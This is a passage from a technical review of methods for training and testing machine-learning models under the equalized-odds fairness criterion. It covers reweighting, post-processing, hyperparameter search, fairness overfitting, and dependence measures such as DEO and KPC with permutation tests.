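The mixture makes the problem tractable because choosing between two classifiers at random averages their error rates and constraint violations. The search then becomes a convex problem, for which the game has a stable solution. The drawback, as usual with randomised predictions, is that identical applicants can receive different decisions.

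The reduction works with any learning algorithm that accepts case weights, including decision trees, whereas adversarial training requires a predictor that can be updated with the discriminator's gradients. The classifier doesn't need A to make predictions for new applicants. But the original method requires a yes-or-no outcome and a categorical attribute, and it usually enforces one condition at a time.

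The version by Boubekraoui and colleagues accepts outcomes with several classes and can combine fairness conditions. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same probability of each predicted class given each true class. With five classes and eight groups, that means 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 separate equalities, many of which will rest on few cases. The team compared its method with six others on seven multi-class and three binary datasets, and reports fairness improvements of up to 92%. Combining demographic parity with equalized odds needs care, because the two conflict when base rates differ.

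*Fair Regression* (2019) extends the reduction to numerical outcomes, but only for demographic parity and a limit on each group's prediction error, not for equalized odds.

### Reweighting the training data

A developer can also change the weights once, before training. The older Reweighing method gives a person with attribute a and outcome y the weight

W(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y).

Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get more weight. In the lending example, this gives both groups the same weighted numbers of repayers and non-repayers:

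| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 60 × 0.75 = 45 | 30 × 1.5 = 45 |
| Non-repayers | 40 × 1.375 = 55 | 70 × 0.786 = 55 |

For a numerical outcome, a pair (a, y) may occur only once, so counting cannot give a useful estimate of its probability. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the probabilities with densities, estimated either from the number of cases within a fixed radius or by kernel density estimation. The method works with continuous attributes, several attributes at once, and any regression algorithm that allows case weights. It has no penalty weight, so the developer has less to tune but cannot choose a point on the trade-off curve.

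The weight simplifies to P(y) / P(y | a), so it requires the same density of Y given A that inverse conditional permutation uses. A developer with many attributes could use a density model such as Lai and Guan's instead of smoothing over all attributes and the outcome together. Weights can still become very large where an outcome is rare for people with certain attributes, and a few cases then dominate training.

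Xi and Yu prove that the trained model satisfies equalized odds on its training data if X ⊥ A | Y, where X excludes the sensitive attribute A. This guarantee is weak because, under that assumption, any prediction computed from X alone satisfies equalized odds even without reweighting. The reweighting helps only when the model also takes A as an input, because it removes the benefit of using A. Proxies for A in X often violate the assumption, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

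These experiments used linear regression, and the results are averages over 20 random splits of each dataset into halves. One task was to predict law students' first-year grades, with race as the sensitive attribute. Another was to predict crime rates in US communities, first with a binary attribute for racial composition. Violations of equalized odds were measured by estimating the conditional mutual information, which is 0 when the condition holds.

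| Method | Law: squared error | Law: violation | Crime: squared error | Crime: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Penalty for individual fairness | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| FairReweighing, radius version | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

FairReweighing had the smallest violation of equalized odds, with similar error, but Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the competing methods was designed for equalized odds. The one in the table is designed to give similar people similar predictions. Comparing FairReweighing with an adversary or a conditional HGR penalty would have been a harder test.

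With the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents as three continuous attributes, the squared error rose from 0.020 to between 0.025 and 0.027. The measured violations for the Black and white percentages fell by 75% or more, and the violation for the Asian percentage was already close to zero. These results need more caution because the measure checks each attribute separately using linear regressions, so it can miss joint and nonlinear dependence. Its printed definition is also inconsistent. The formula compares how well Y and Ŷ together predict A with how well Y alone does, but the description of the estimator uses Ŷ alone in the second step. Taken literally, that would measure a violation of sufficiency.

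When the outcome and the attribute are both binary, FairReweighing gives the same results as Reweighing. On a heart disease dataset, both reduced the difference in true positive rates between women and men from 12 percentage points to 1 and lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 80.7%.

### Adjusting the outputs of a finished model

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues can also start from a score and set a separate threshold for each group. Raising the threshold lowers both the true and the false positive rate, so each group has a curve of rate pairs that it can reach. Equalized odds requires the same pair in every group. If two groups' curves cross at a useful point, one threshold per group is enough. Otherwise, the bank can choose at random between two thresholds for the group with the better curve, making that group's decisions less accurate so that its rates match the other group's.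 On Adult, post-processing reduced the gap in true positive rates to 2.1 points, about the same as Cauchy–Schwarz, but accuracy was almost three points lower. The method suits yes-or-no outcomes with a few groups and needs A for every new case.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, avoid the need for A by running the model once with each value of a binary attribute and averaging the two predictions. This removes the direct effect of A but not the effect of proxies. If the original model never used A, the two predictions are identical and averaging changes nothing. They report reductions of up to 45% in one measure of equalized odds, with accuracy within half a percentage point of the original models.

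Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, use an adversarial penalty but apply it after ordinary training. Their fairness adjuster leaves the original model fixed and trains a second model, g, whose output they add to the original prediction. For regression, g minimises

Σ g(X)² + λ × fairness penalty(Ŷ + g(X)).

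The first term keeps the correction small by comparing the new predictions with the old ones, so this step does not require the true outcomes. The original model can be a commercial system that the developer cannot retrain. An adversary can supply the penalty, so the adjuster makes adversarial training easier to apply but not more stable.

Eberhard and colleagues proved that for ordinary least squares with a convex penalty, the adjuster gives the same model as training with the penalty from the start. This is because the squared error of any other linear model equals the least-squares error plus the squared distance between its predictions and those of the least-squares model. The least-squares error is fixed, so minimising the total error is the same as minimising the change in predictions.

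In the linear example of Romano and colleagues, least squares gave coefficients of 1.5 and 2.96, and equalized odds required them to be equal. The two features have mean squares of 1.8 and 8.2 across both groups. The shared coefficient that changes the predictions least is therefore (1.8 × 1.5 + 8.2 × 2.96) / 10 = 2.7, which also minimises the prediction error under the constraint.

The two approaches can differ for other models, so Eberhard and colleagues compared them using boosted decision trees on three datasets, with 50 random seeds and five-fold cross-validation.

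| | German credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary | 70.55% | 80.36% | 66.29% |
| Accuracy, adversarial | 69.80% | 78.02% | 65.88% |
| Accuracy, adjuster | 69.77% | 77.95% | 65.84% |
| Ratio of favourable predictions, ordinary | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Ratio of favourable predictions, adversarial | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of favourable predictions, adjuster | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

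The paper describes the adjusted models as approximately achieving equalized odds, but it measures the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, and a ratio of 1 means demographic parity. The close match is therefore weak evidence of equalized odds, which the paper elsewhere lists as future work. An adversary for equalized odds would also need Y as an input, so the adjuster would lose the advantage of working without true outcomes.

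The German and Adult datasets are weak tests even for demographic parity. About 70% of the people in the German data belong to one class, so a constant prediction would be as accurate as either fair model and have a ratio of exactly 1. On Adult, the ordinary model predicted a high income for almost no women, which makes it an unusual starting point. COMPAS gives the clearest support, with accuracies only 0.04 points apart.

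### Which method suits which data

The table lists the kinds of data each method can handle when the aim is equalized odds. The fairness adjuster is omitted because what it can handle depends on the penalty the developer chooses.

| Method | Outcome Y | Sensitive attribute A | Needs A for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional HGR penalty | Class or number | One, of any type | No |
| Mutual information from counts | Class | Categories and their combinations | No |
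| Exponentiated-gradient reduction | Class | Categories and their combinations | No |
| FairReweighing | Class or number | One or several, including numbers | Only if the model uses it |
| Group thresholds | Yes or no | A few groups | Yes |

With binary labels and few groups, equalized odds requires only a few rates to be equal across groups, so a developer can usually enforce it without an adversary. The reduction suits decision trees and cases where someone has to state the permitted violation in advance. For a neural network, it is simpler to penalize differences between the groups' average scores within each outcome class, though this ignores differences in spread. Group thresholds take the least work if a model already exists and the law allows the bank to use A in its decisions.

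For a continuous outcome with one attribute, FairReweighing takes only a density estimate and one ordinary training run, so it makes sense to try it first. The developer then has to test the predictions on new cases, because the theorem rarely applies to real features. If the predictions still clearly violate equalized odds, the developer can use the conditional HGR penalty, which targets that condition directly and has an adjustable strength. The other option is to train against a discriminator, which needs comparison copies that are relatively easy to make for a single attribute.

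Developers have fewer choices when there are several sensitive attributes of mixed type. Merging the attributes into groups soon leaves too few people in each group. Averaged HGR penalties miss joint dependence, and the density estimates in FairReweighing become less reliable with each added attribute. In this case, developers have the strongest reason to accept unstable training in exchange for the flexibility of FairICP's discriminator.

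However, a weaker condition may be enough. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, require only that the average prediction be the same for all values of A. They train a second network to predict Ŷ from A, and penalise the variance of its output. This network estimates the average prediction at each value of A and is not trained against the predictor. On the crime data, with ten continuous demographic attributes, their two algorithms and a kernel-based penalty had the lowest errors at most levels of remaining disparity, ahead of adversarial debiasing. A version for equalized odds would also need Y as an input to the second network, and would still not remove differences in the spread of predictions.

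## Setting the penalty weight and the other hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the size of the gradient steps), the batch size and the number of epochs. Every method with an independence penalty adds a penalty weight, and adversarial methods add further settings for their second model. Developers usually train models with many different settings and compare them on validation data, which the models did not train on. An independence penalty makes this search slower and noisier, and often no setting is clearly best.

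### Two objectives

A developer who trains with a penalty has to weigh validation loss against a measure of dependence, rather than just pick the setting with the lowest loss as in ordinary learning. Romano and colleagues found it hard to automate the search for settings that predict accurately and also pass their statistical test of equalized odds. P-values are a poor guide for this search. If a model satisfies equalized odds, its p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two equally fair models can get 0.1 and 0.9. On a small validation set, the test also misses moderate violations.

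The developer can instead merge the two objectives into one score. Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, use a score that, for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, equals

(S − 0.5) / 0.5 × (1 − σ / 0.5),

where S is the average of the two groups' accuracies and σ is their standard deviation. A model with accuracies of 85% and 75% scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, the same as a model with 77% in both groups. The score therefore gives up three points of average accuracy to close a ten-point gap, whether or not the developer would accept that exchange.

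Sahyouni and colleagues trained models on the Adult census data with 100 combinations of two weights, running each combination five times. Ω multiplies the cross-entropy loss, and β multiplies the term for differences between women and men. The table shows some of their better combinations, with standard deviations across runs.

| Ω | β | Combined score | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
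| 100 | 5 | 0.632 ± 0.014 | 0.126 ± 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.622 ± 0.006 | 0.113 ± 0.038 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.621 ± 0.009 | 0.111 ± 0.010 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.617 ± 0.005 | 0.090 ± 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.593 ± 0.008 | 0.052 ± 0.052 |

The combination with the highest score also has the largest violation. A developer who had set a limit of 0.10 on the violation in advance would choose Ω = 10 and β = 3, and the score would be only 0.015 lower. In the last row, the violation varies between runs by as much as its typical size, so a single run is weak evidence about that setting.

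The two weights also interact. Raising β reduced the violation more when Ω was small, while changing Ω had no consistent effect on the violation. A developer who tunes the weights one at a time can miss the best combination, even though this method has no adversary.

### Noisy estimates of dependence

Measures of equalized odds compare people within each combination of group and outcome, and some of these cells are small. The COMPAS data that Lai and Guan use contain 5,278 people. In 10-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into ten parts, here of about 528 people each, and trains ten times, each time leaving out a different part for evaluation. Race, sex and the outcome have two values each, so they divide each part into eight cells with an average of 66 people.

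Suppose a model labels half of every cell as high risk, which satisfies equalized odds exactly. By chance, a cell's measured rate in one part will differ from the overall rate for that outcome by about 4 percentage points on average. If the measure uses absolute differences, these deviations cannot cancel, so averaging over the ten parts does not remove the error. Pooling the held-out predictions from all ten parts and measuring the dependence once can reduce it to about 1.3 points.

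### How the penalty weight interacts with training

The objective of Fair Dummies Learning (FDL) gives the prediction loss a weight of 1 − μ. For regression, Romano and colleagues trained the predictor by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, so the effective learning rate for the prediction loss is 0.006 at μ = 0.4 but only 0.001 at μ = 0.9. After the same number of epochs, the model with the larger μ may have learned less, and some of its extra error would disappear with longer training. The number of epochs therefore has to be tuned for each μ. The Adam optimiser's adaptive steps reduce this slowdown but do not always remove it.

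The discriminator's strength also matters, because raising μ changes little if the discriminator cannot keep up with the predictor. In their regression experiments, Lai and Guan fix the discriminator's learning rate at 0.0001 and use learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 for the predictor. A weak discriminator has the same near-chance loss as one facing a fair predictor, so the hyperparameter search needs a separate measure of dependence.

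### The grids in the two main papers

Romano and colleagues tuned each method once, by 10-fold cross-validation on the entire dataset, and kept the chosen settings for all later experiments. They describe the process as computationally intensive and partly manual. Lai and Guan followed the same procedure and then compared the methods on 100 random splits into training and test sets.

The table lists the settings searched for neural networks. "Debiasing" is the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues, and HGR is the penalty based on maximal correlation. Nursery is a dataset of nursery school applications with four outcome classes. The last column is the product of the numbers of options, but a partly manual search may not have tried every combination.

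| Method and task | Penalty weights | Other settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020 paper** | | | |
| FDL, regression | 0.4 to 0.9 | 20–100 epochs; 40–80 gradient steps per round; covariance weight γ of 1, 10 or 20 | 540 |
| FDL, Nursery | 0.9 to 0.999999 | 1 or 2 gradient steps per round; γ from 0.00001 to 0.01 | 48 |
| Debiasing, regression | 0.2 to 0.99 | Learning rate 0.001–0.1; batches of 64 or 128; 2–40 epochs of pre-training; 50–400 further epochs | 1,800 |
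| Debiasing, Nursery | 0.9 to 0.999999 | 1 or 2 epochs of pre-training; 20–200 further epochs | 60 |
| HGR, regression | 0.1 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.001 or 0.01; batches of 128 or 256; 10–100 epochs | 288 |
| HGR, Nursery | 0.9 to 0.99 | Learning rate 0.001 or 0.01; 10–50 epochs | 100 |
| **2025 paper** | | | |
| FairICP and FDL, regression | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.0001–0.01; batches of 16–64; 20–100 epochs | 405 |
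| FairICP and FDL, classification | 0 to 0.9 | As above, but batches of 128 or 256 and 20–200 epochs; discriminator's learning rate 0.00001–0.001 | 1,080 |
| HGR, regression | 0 to 16 | Learning rate 0.0001–0.01; batches of 16–64; 20–100 epochs | 405 |
| HGR, classification | 0 to 1.5 | Learning rate 0.0001–0.01; batches of 64–256; 20–100 epochs | 405 |

Penalty weights may not be comparable across methods and tasks. In the form λ = μ / (1 − μ), the FDL weights that Romano and colleagues searched run from 0.67 to 9 for regression and from 9 to almost a million for Nursery. The paper does not list the values they chose. The number of gradient steps, the optimiser and the loss also differ between the two tasks, so the ranges alone don't show why Nursery needed larger weights.

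Such differences come partly from units. Multiplying a numerical outcome by 10 multiplies its squared error by 100. λ must then also be 100 times larger to keep the same balance between accuracy and independence, which moves μ from 0.5 to 0.99. The penalties also have different scales. An HGR coefficient lies between 0 and 1, while the loss of an optimal discriminator lies between 0 and log 4. Lai and Guan vary the trade-off parameter from 0.5 to 100 for the exponentiated-gradient reduction and from 0.001 to 0.03 for the subgroup method of Kearns and colleagues. Comparing two methods at equal weights is therefore meaningless, and a fair comparison has to match them on measured dependence or prediction loss.

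### What a full search costs

The largest dataset in Lai and Guan's experiments is ACSIncome, from which they use the census records of 100,000 people. Without the choice of epochs, FairICP's classification grid has 2 batch sizes, 3 learning rates for the predictor, 3 for the discriminator and 6 penalty weights, or 108 combinations. One fit takes about 681 seconds, so 10-fold cross-validation takes

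108 × 10 × 681 seconds ≈ 735,000 seconds,

or about 8.5 days if the fits run one after another. The number of epochs need not add much, because the developer can save the model at regular intervals during one long run. But cross-validation trains on 90% of the data, whereas the experiments trained on 60%. If the time per fit grows in proportion, the search takes nearly 13 days.

Even at 8.5 days per search, repeating the search for each of 100 random splits would take about 2.3 years, which explains the appeal of tuning once. For a dataset of this size, using a single validation set is faster and cuts the search to about 20 hours. With 20,000 people in that set, the estimates would be fairly precise without cross-validation. Cross-validation helps more on small datasets, where each fit also takes less time.

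### Optimism from reused data

After cross-validation on the entire dataset, every row has influenced the choice of settings, so testing on any of those rows tends to give better results than testing on new data would. Romano and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by comparing the methods on new splits of the same rows, different from the splits used in tuning, but concede that "some optimism, however, remains".

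Both papers argue that the comparison between methods is still meaningful because every method went through the same procedure. This argument would be more convincing if the searches had been the same size. For each penalty weight in the classification experiments, Lai and Guan's neural network grid has 180 combinations for FairICP and FDL, 45 for HGR, and 4 each for the reduction and the method of Kearns and colleagues.

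Suppose all settings are equally good and each measured error rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of 4 measured error rates will then be about 0.5 points too low, and the lowest of 180 about 1.4 points too low. Later tests of the chosen setting on the same rows can repeat part of this error. The effect is smaller in practice because settings evaluated on the same data share much of their error. It is probably negligible for the 100,000 people in ACSIncome and more of a concern for the crime data, which have 1,994 communities and 122 features.

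A larger grid can also give a method a real advantage by including better settings. Adversarial methods have more hyperparameters to tune, so they may need a larger search, but the other methods should then get the same computing time.

Lai and Guan probably used test results to choose the final penalty weights for their main table. They chose each method's weight so that all methods had similar levels of dependence, measured by kernel partial correlation (KPC), but they describe only training and test sets and report KPC only on the test sets. This is unlikely to distort the comparison much, since each figure is an average over 100 splits and each method had only a handful of weights. Their full trade-off curves also show the results at other weights. However, a developer has to choose a weight before seeing test results, and the table does not show how well that would work. Sahyouni and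 colleagues also describe only a training set and a test set, although they compared 100 combinations of weights.

### Whether some settings are reliably fairer

A developer could avoid much of the search if certain settings produced fairer models on every dataset. Earlier research had suggested that some settings consistently make models less fair, such as certain limits on how many features a decision tree considers at each split.

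Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether such findings hold under small changes to the data. They estimated which variables influence which others in six datasets. The direction of an influence was often unclear from the data, such as whether gender affects occupation or the reverse, so they generated artificial datasets for the different possibilities. They then ran a four-hour search for fair hyperparameters on each original dataset and checked whether the settings remained fairer on the artificial ones.

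For logistic regression, the effects of hyperparameters on group fairness were consistent, but those of two post-processing methods, including group thresholds, mostly were not. Removing gender from the features was also unreliable, as it lowered the difference in true positive rates by 0.13 in one version of the Adult data and raised it by 0.09 in another.

The result for logistic regression is encouraging, but it concerns ordinary classifiers and true positive rates, so it provides little evidence about penalty weights or discriminators. A developer can start a search from published settings but still has to check them on the data at hand.

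### Fairness that disappears on new data

A flexible model can satisfy an independence condition on its training data and violate it on new cases. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured this on the COMPAS data with gender as the sensitive attribute. They compared an ordinary neural network with networks trained under three fairness penalties. All the networks had larger violations on new data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. Compared with the ordinary network, some penalties reduced this gap, but others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

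Laakom and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the expected increase in the violation. For equalized odds with two groups and two outcomes, they measure the violation as the difference in average score among people with Y = 1 plus the difference among people with Y = 0. If the cell sizes are treated as fixed, the simplest version of the bound is

√(2n × I) / (n_min + 2),

where n is the number of training cases, n_min is the size of the smallest cell, and I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model. I is large if the model memorises individual cases. A search that compares many settings on the same data can also increase it, since the final model then depends more closely on those data.

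In the earlier lending example, the smallest cell among the 200 applicants is the 30 repayers from group 2, and the bound for equalized odds is 0.63 × √I. With 2,000 applicants in the same proportions, it falls to 0.21 × √I. The bound for demographic parity depends only on the sizes of the two groups, and with 200 applicants it is 0.20 × √I. Equalized odds is therefore likely to need more data, particularly when few people in one group have a certain outcome.

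For large networks, the term I can be so large that this version of the bound is uninformative and hard to compute. In their experiments, Laakom and colleagues used a tighter version based on differences in the measured violation, which followed the observed increases closely. The bounds apply to the average over many training sets, so they guarantee nothing about a particular model.

As a simple remedy, the theory suggests drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training cases from COMPAS, this lowered the gap between women's and men's average scores on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty, from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, and only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. These tests measured demographic parity. For equalized odds, the bound suggests balancing the combinations of group and outcome. In FDL or FairICP, the developer would have to make the comparison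 copies from the balanced data, so that A and Ã have the same distribution in each batch.

Validation data help to detect this kind of overfitting, but the search can overfit to them too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, study methods that transform the features so that any later prediction approximately satisfies demographic parity. They split each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and set a limit on the difference in positive prediction rates between groups before tuning. For each method, they trained each setting at least three times, kept the settings that met the limit on the validation data, and chose among these by predictive performance. Four of the six competing methods could meet the limit on the validation data but often exceeded it on the test data.

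Luo and colleagues' own method adds a fairness test on data held back from the search. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the difference and accepts the model only if the bound is within the limit. If the model fails, the method returns no model instead of trying another one on the same data. If an unfair model had a 10% chance of passing the test, a developer who tested ten unfair models independently would have a 65% chance that at least one passed. In the experiments, the method stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended, and still returned a model in at least 90% of them. The guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which Luo and colleagues approximate by training one separately.

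### A sounder procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to enforce equalized odds:

1. Set aside a test set before any tuning, with enough people in every combination of group and outcome. Divide the remaining data into training and validation sets, or use cross-validation if there are few cases.
2. Choose the measure of dependence and the highest acceptable value.
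3. Give every method the same search budget, in computing time or number of fits, and include an ordinary model without a penalty.
4. Train each promising setting with several random seeds, and record the prediction loss and dependence on the validation data for each run.
5. Discard settings that exceed the limit, and choose the one with the lowest prediction loss among the rest. If no setting meets the limit, report this instead of raising the limit afterwards.
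6. Evaluate the chosen model once on the test set, and report the result even if it exceeds the limit.

The search favours settings that did well on the validation data by chance, so the limit in step 5 should be somewhat stricter than the one the final model has to meet. Luo and colleagues do something similar by inflating their confidence bound during the search. The variation between runs in step 4 also matters. If the average violation is 0.03 but single runs range from 0.01 to 0.08, the developer may well deploy a model that exceeds a limit of 0.05.

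The limit has to be one that the test set is large enough to verify. Suppose a bank approves about 80% of repayers in two groups, measures a gap of 1 percentage point, and wants to show with 95% confidence that group 2's true rate is no more than 4 points below group 1's. The bank would need about 960 repayers from each group in the test set. Equalized odds also requires a check on non-repayers, and more groups require more comparisons. With a few hundred test cases, a developer can estimate the violation but cannot confirm that it is below a strict limit.

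If a dataset is too small to spare a separate test set, the developer can use nested cross-validation, which tests on every row without letting that row influence the settings used to predict it. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and runs the complete search five times, each time holding out one part and using it only to evaluate the selected model. The five searches may choose different settings, so the result measures the performance of the whole procedure rather than of one particular model. With FairICP's classification grid and ten inner folds, nested cross-validation would take almost four days on COMPAS and about six weeks on ACSIncome.

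The developer should also report the whole trade-off curve. After fixing the final choice, they can use the test data to evaluate the best setting found for each penalty weight, and plot prediction loss against dependence, showing the spread across seeds or splits. Readers can then compare methods at the same level of dependence, even though the methods' weights have different scales. They can also see how much accuracy would be lost under a different limit on dependence.

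## Measuring and testing the dependence that remains

To check equalized odds, a developer with a finished model and a fresh test set can measure how strongly the predictions depend on A given Y and test whether that dependence could be due to chance. A large gap may be compatible with equalized odds if the sample is small, and a tiny gap may rule it out if the sample is very large.

### DEO adds up gaps in rates

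For yes-or-no decisions and discrete groups, a common measure of size is

DEO = Σ |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y)|,

where the sum runs over all groups a and both outcomes y. Take again the bank that approves 80% of the 60 repayers in group 1, 60% of the 30 repayers in group 2, and 10% of non-repayers in both groups. It approves 73.3% of all repayers, so the gaps are 6.7 and 13.3 percentage points, and DEO is 0.20. With two groups, DEO is always the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

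The DEO sum has more terms when there are more groups, so DEO values are comparable only between models evaluated on the same groups. Lai and Guan report a DEO of 0.858 for an unpenalised model on the COMPAS data, where two races and two sexes give eight terms, so the average gap is about 11 percentage points.

Chance also inflates DEO, as it does any sum of absolute gaps. On a COMPAS test set of about 2,110 people split equally among eight combinations of group and outcome, a model that labels half of them high risk regardless of group and outcome would still have an average DEO of about 0.17.

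DEO cannot handle a continuous attribute or a numerical outcome unless the developer cuts it into bands. It also doesn't measure score differences that leave decisions unchanged, such as when one group's repayers score 0.9 and another's score 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5.

### KPC compares whole distributions

Kernel partial correlation (KPC), which Huang, Deb and Sen developed in 2022, works for numerical predictions and for several attributes of any type. Lai and Guan use it as their main measure. It is defined as

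KPC = E[MMD²(P(Ŷ | Y, A), P(Ŷ | Y))] / E[MMD²(δ(Ŷ), P(Ŷ | Y))].

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two predictions are. The numerator measures how much the distribution of predictions among people with the same outcome shifts when we also learn A. The denominator measures the shift when we learn the prediction itself, because δ(Ŷ) puts all probability on the actual prediction. With a suitable kernel, KPC is 0 exactly when equalized odds holds, and 1 exactly when A and Y together determine the prediction.

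A linear model shows what the ratio means. Suppose

Ŷ = αY + βA + ε,

where Y, A and ε are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With a linear kernel, MMD² is the squared difference between two means. The average prediction is αY + βA given Y and A, and αY given Y alone, so the numerator is the average of (βA)², which is β². The denominator is the average of (βA + ε)², which is β² + 1. Therefore

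KPC = β² / (1 + β²),

the squared partial correlation between Ŷ and A given Y. A KPC of 0.13, which Lai and Guan report for an unpenalised model of crime rates, corresponds to a correlation of √0.13 ≈ 0.36. This conversion is only a rough guide, because real predictions are rarely linear in A and Y, and a linear kernel detects only differences in averages.

For yes-or-no decisions the kernel cancels out, and KPC is the share of the variance in decisions, after accounting for Y, that A explains. KPC is 0.029 in the lending example, so a value that looks negligible can correspond to approving 80% of repayers in one group and 60% in the other.

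A report of KPC for scores should name the kernel, because the value can depend on it. Suppose that, among people with the same outcome, everyone in one group gets a score of 0.5, while half of an equally large group gets 0.2 and the other half gets 0.8. With a linear kernel, KPC is 0 because both groups have the same average score. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3, it is 0.29, and it approaches 0.6 as the width shrinks.

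KPC also depends on the relative sizes of the groups in the sample. If group 2 in the lending example shrinks from 100 applicants to 10 and all approval rates stay the same, KPC falls from 0.029 to 0.008. DEO stays at 0.20 because it weights every group equally. A developer worried about a small minority should check the rates for each group as well as KPC.

Another option is the conditional mutual information, which Xi and Yu used to evaluate FairReweighing. For a categorical attribute, the estimate averages

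log[ρ(a | y, ŷ) / ρ(a | y)]

over the test cases, where each ρ is the probability that a trained classifier gives to a person's actual attribute. They extend it to continuous attributes by replacing the classifiers with regression models that output probabilities. If the classifier in the numerator fails to use ŷ, it hides the violation, as a weak adversary does.

### A test based on comparison copies

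To test whether the dependence could be zero, a developer can compare the real attributes with copies that satisfy equalized odds by construction. The test by Romano and colleagues applies to any finished model, however the developer trained it:

1. Split the test data into two parts. On the first part, train a model r to predict Ŷ from A and Y.
2. On the second part, calculate a statistic t\*, such as the mean squared difference between Ŷ and r(A, Y).
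3. Make K comparison copies of A for the second part, and recalculate the statistic with each copy in place of A. Call the results t(1) to t(K).
4. Calculate the p-value:

   p = (1 + number of copies that look at least as dependent as the real data) / (K + 1).

Lai and Guan make the copies by inverse conditional permutation and use KPC as the statistic, so they do not need the model r.

If equalized odds holds, the real attributes and the copies are interchangeable, so t\* is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 statistics. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. The 1 in the numerator counts the real data, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01 with 99 copies and 0.001 with 999.

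This guarantee holds for any statistic, and a badly trained r makes the test less sensitive but still valid. The guarantee requires exact copies, independent test cases, and a model fitted on other data. Several loans to the same household would not be independent.

### Which way the inequality points

A copy counts as "at least as dependent" as the real data if its KPC is at least as large or, when the statistic is prediction error, if its error is at least as small. Dependence raises KPC but lowers prediction error, because the real A helps r predict Ŷ and a copy does not. The table shows both statistics for the 90 repayers in the lending example, assuming r has learned the true approval rates.

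| Statistic | Real groups | Average copy | Copies to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of r | 0.187 | 0.204 | t(k) ≤ t\* |
| KPC among repayers | 0.045 | about 0.01 | t(k) ≥ t\* |

Reversing the inequality in the p-value calculation lets models pass the test when their predictions depend most on the sensitive attribute. If the real data show more dependence than all 99 permuted copies, the correct p-value is 0.01 and the reversed one is 1.

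Some published formulas have the inequality the wrong way round. The June 2020 preprint by Romano and colleagues counts copies with t\* ≤ t(k), which is wrong for a squared error. The final version corrects this to t\* ≥ t(k). Lai and Guan also print t\* ≥ t(k), but this is wrong for KPC.

These are probably misprints rather than errors in the experiments. The preprint reports a p-value of 0.001 for a least-squares model that clearly violates equalized odds, and Lai and Guan's test rejects unpenalised models much more often than penalised ones. The printed formulas would give the opposite pattern. A developer can first check an implementation of the test on a model with a known, large violation, which should give a small p-value.

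### Violations that the statistic cannot detect

The model r detects only differences in averages, as does an adversary that minimises squared error, so the test misses cases where the groups' predictions differ only in spread. KPC with a suitable kernel can detect these differences.

For outcomes with several classes, Romano and colleagues use only the probability that the model gives to a person's true class. They train r to predict this probability and measure r's cross-entropy. They found this more powerful than using all the class probabilities, but the test would rarely detect group differences in how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. For example, a model could give the true class a probability of 0.6 in both groups, but put the remaining 0.4 on a better class for one group and on a worse class for the other.

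Simpler tests are available in some cases. If Ŷ, A and Y are all categorical, a developer can use standard tests for contingency tables, but these have much power only when there are few categories. For numerical outcomes, a developer could fit a linear model of Ŷ and test whether its slope in Y differs between groups, but this test is valid only if the relationship is linear.

### When the copies are wrong

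The test checks whether the real triples differ from the artificial ones. If the copies have the wrong relationship to Y, the triples can differ even when the model is fair.

The test can report violations that don't exist if the copies of A depend too weakly on Y, as can happen when A is shuffled within wide bands of Y. Copies that are too close to the real A make the test miss violations.

More data can make false alarms more likely. As He and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, a test with enough cases or a sensitive enough statistic will detect the flaw in the copies and reject conditional independence even when it holds. A larger test set therefore requires a more accurate estimate of the distribution from which the copies are drawn.

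Lai and Guan acknowledge the problem. They test with the true density of Y given A in their simulations, but have to estimate it on real data. They point out that KPC itself doesn't need this estimate, which is a good reason to report it alongside the p-value.

A test of a FairICP model may also miss remaining dependence if it generates copies of the sensitive attribute from the same inaccurate density estimate used in training, because training makes the model look fair relative to those copies. A developer can reduce this risk by estimating the density for the test from separate data, preferably with a different method.

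### What a large p-value does not show

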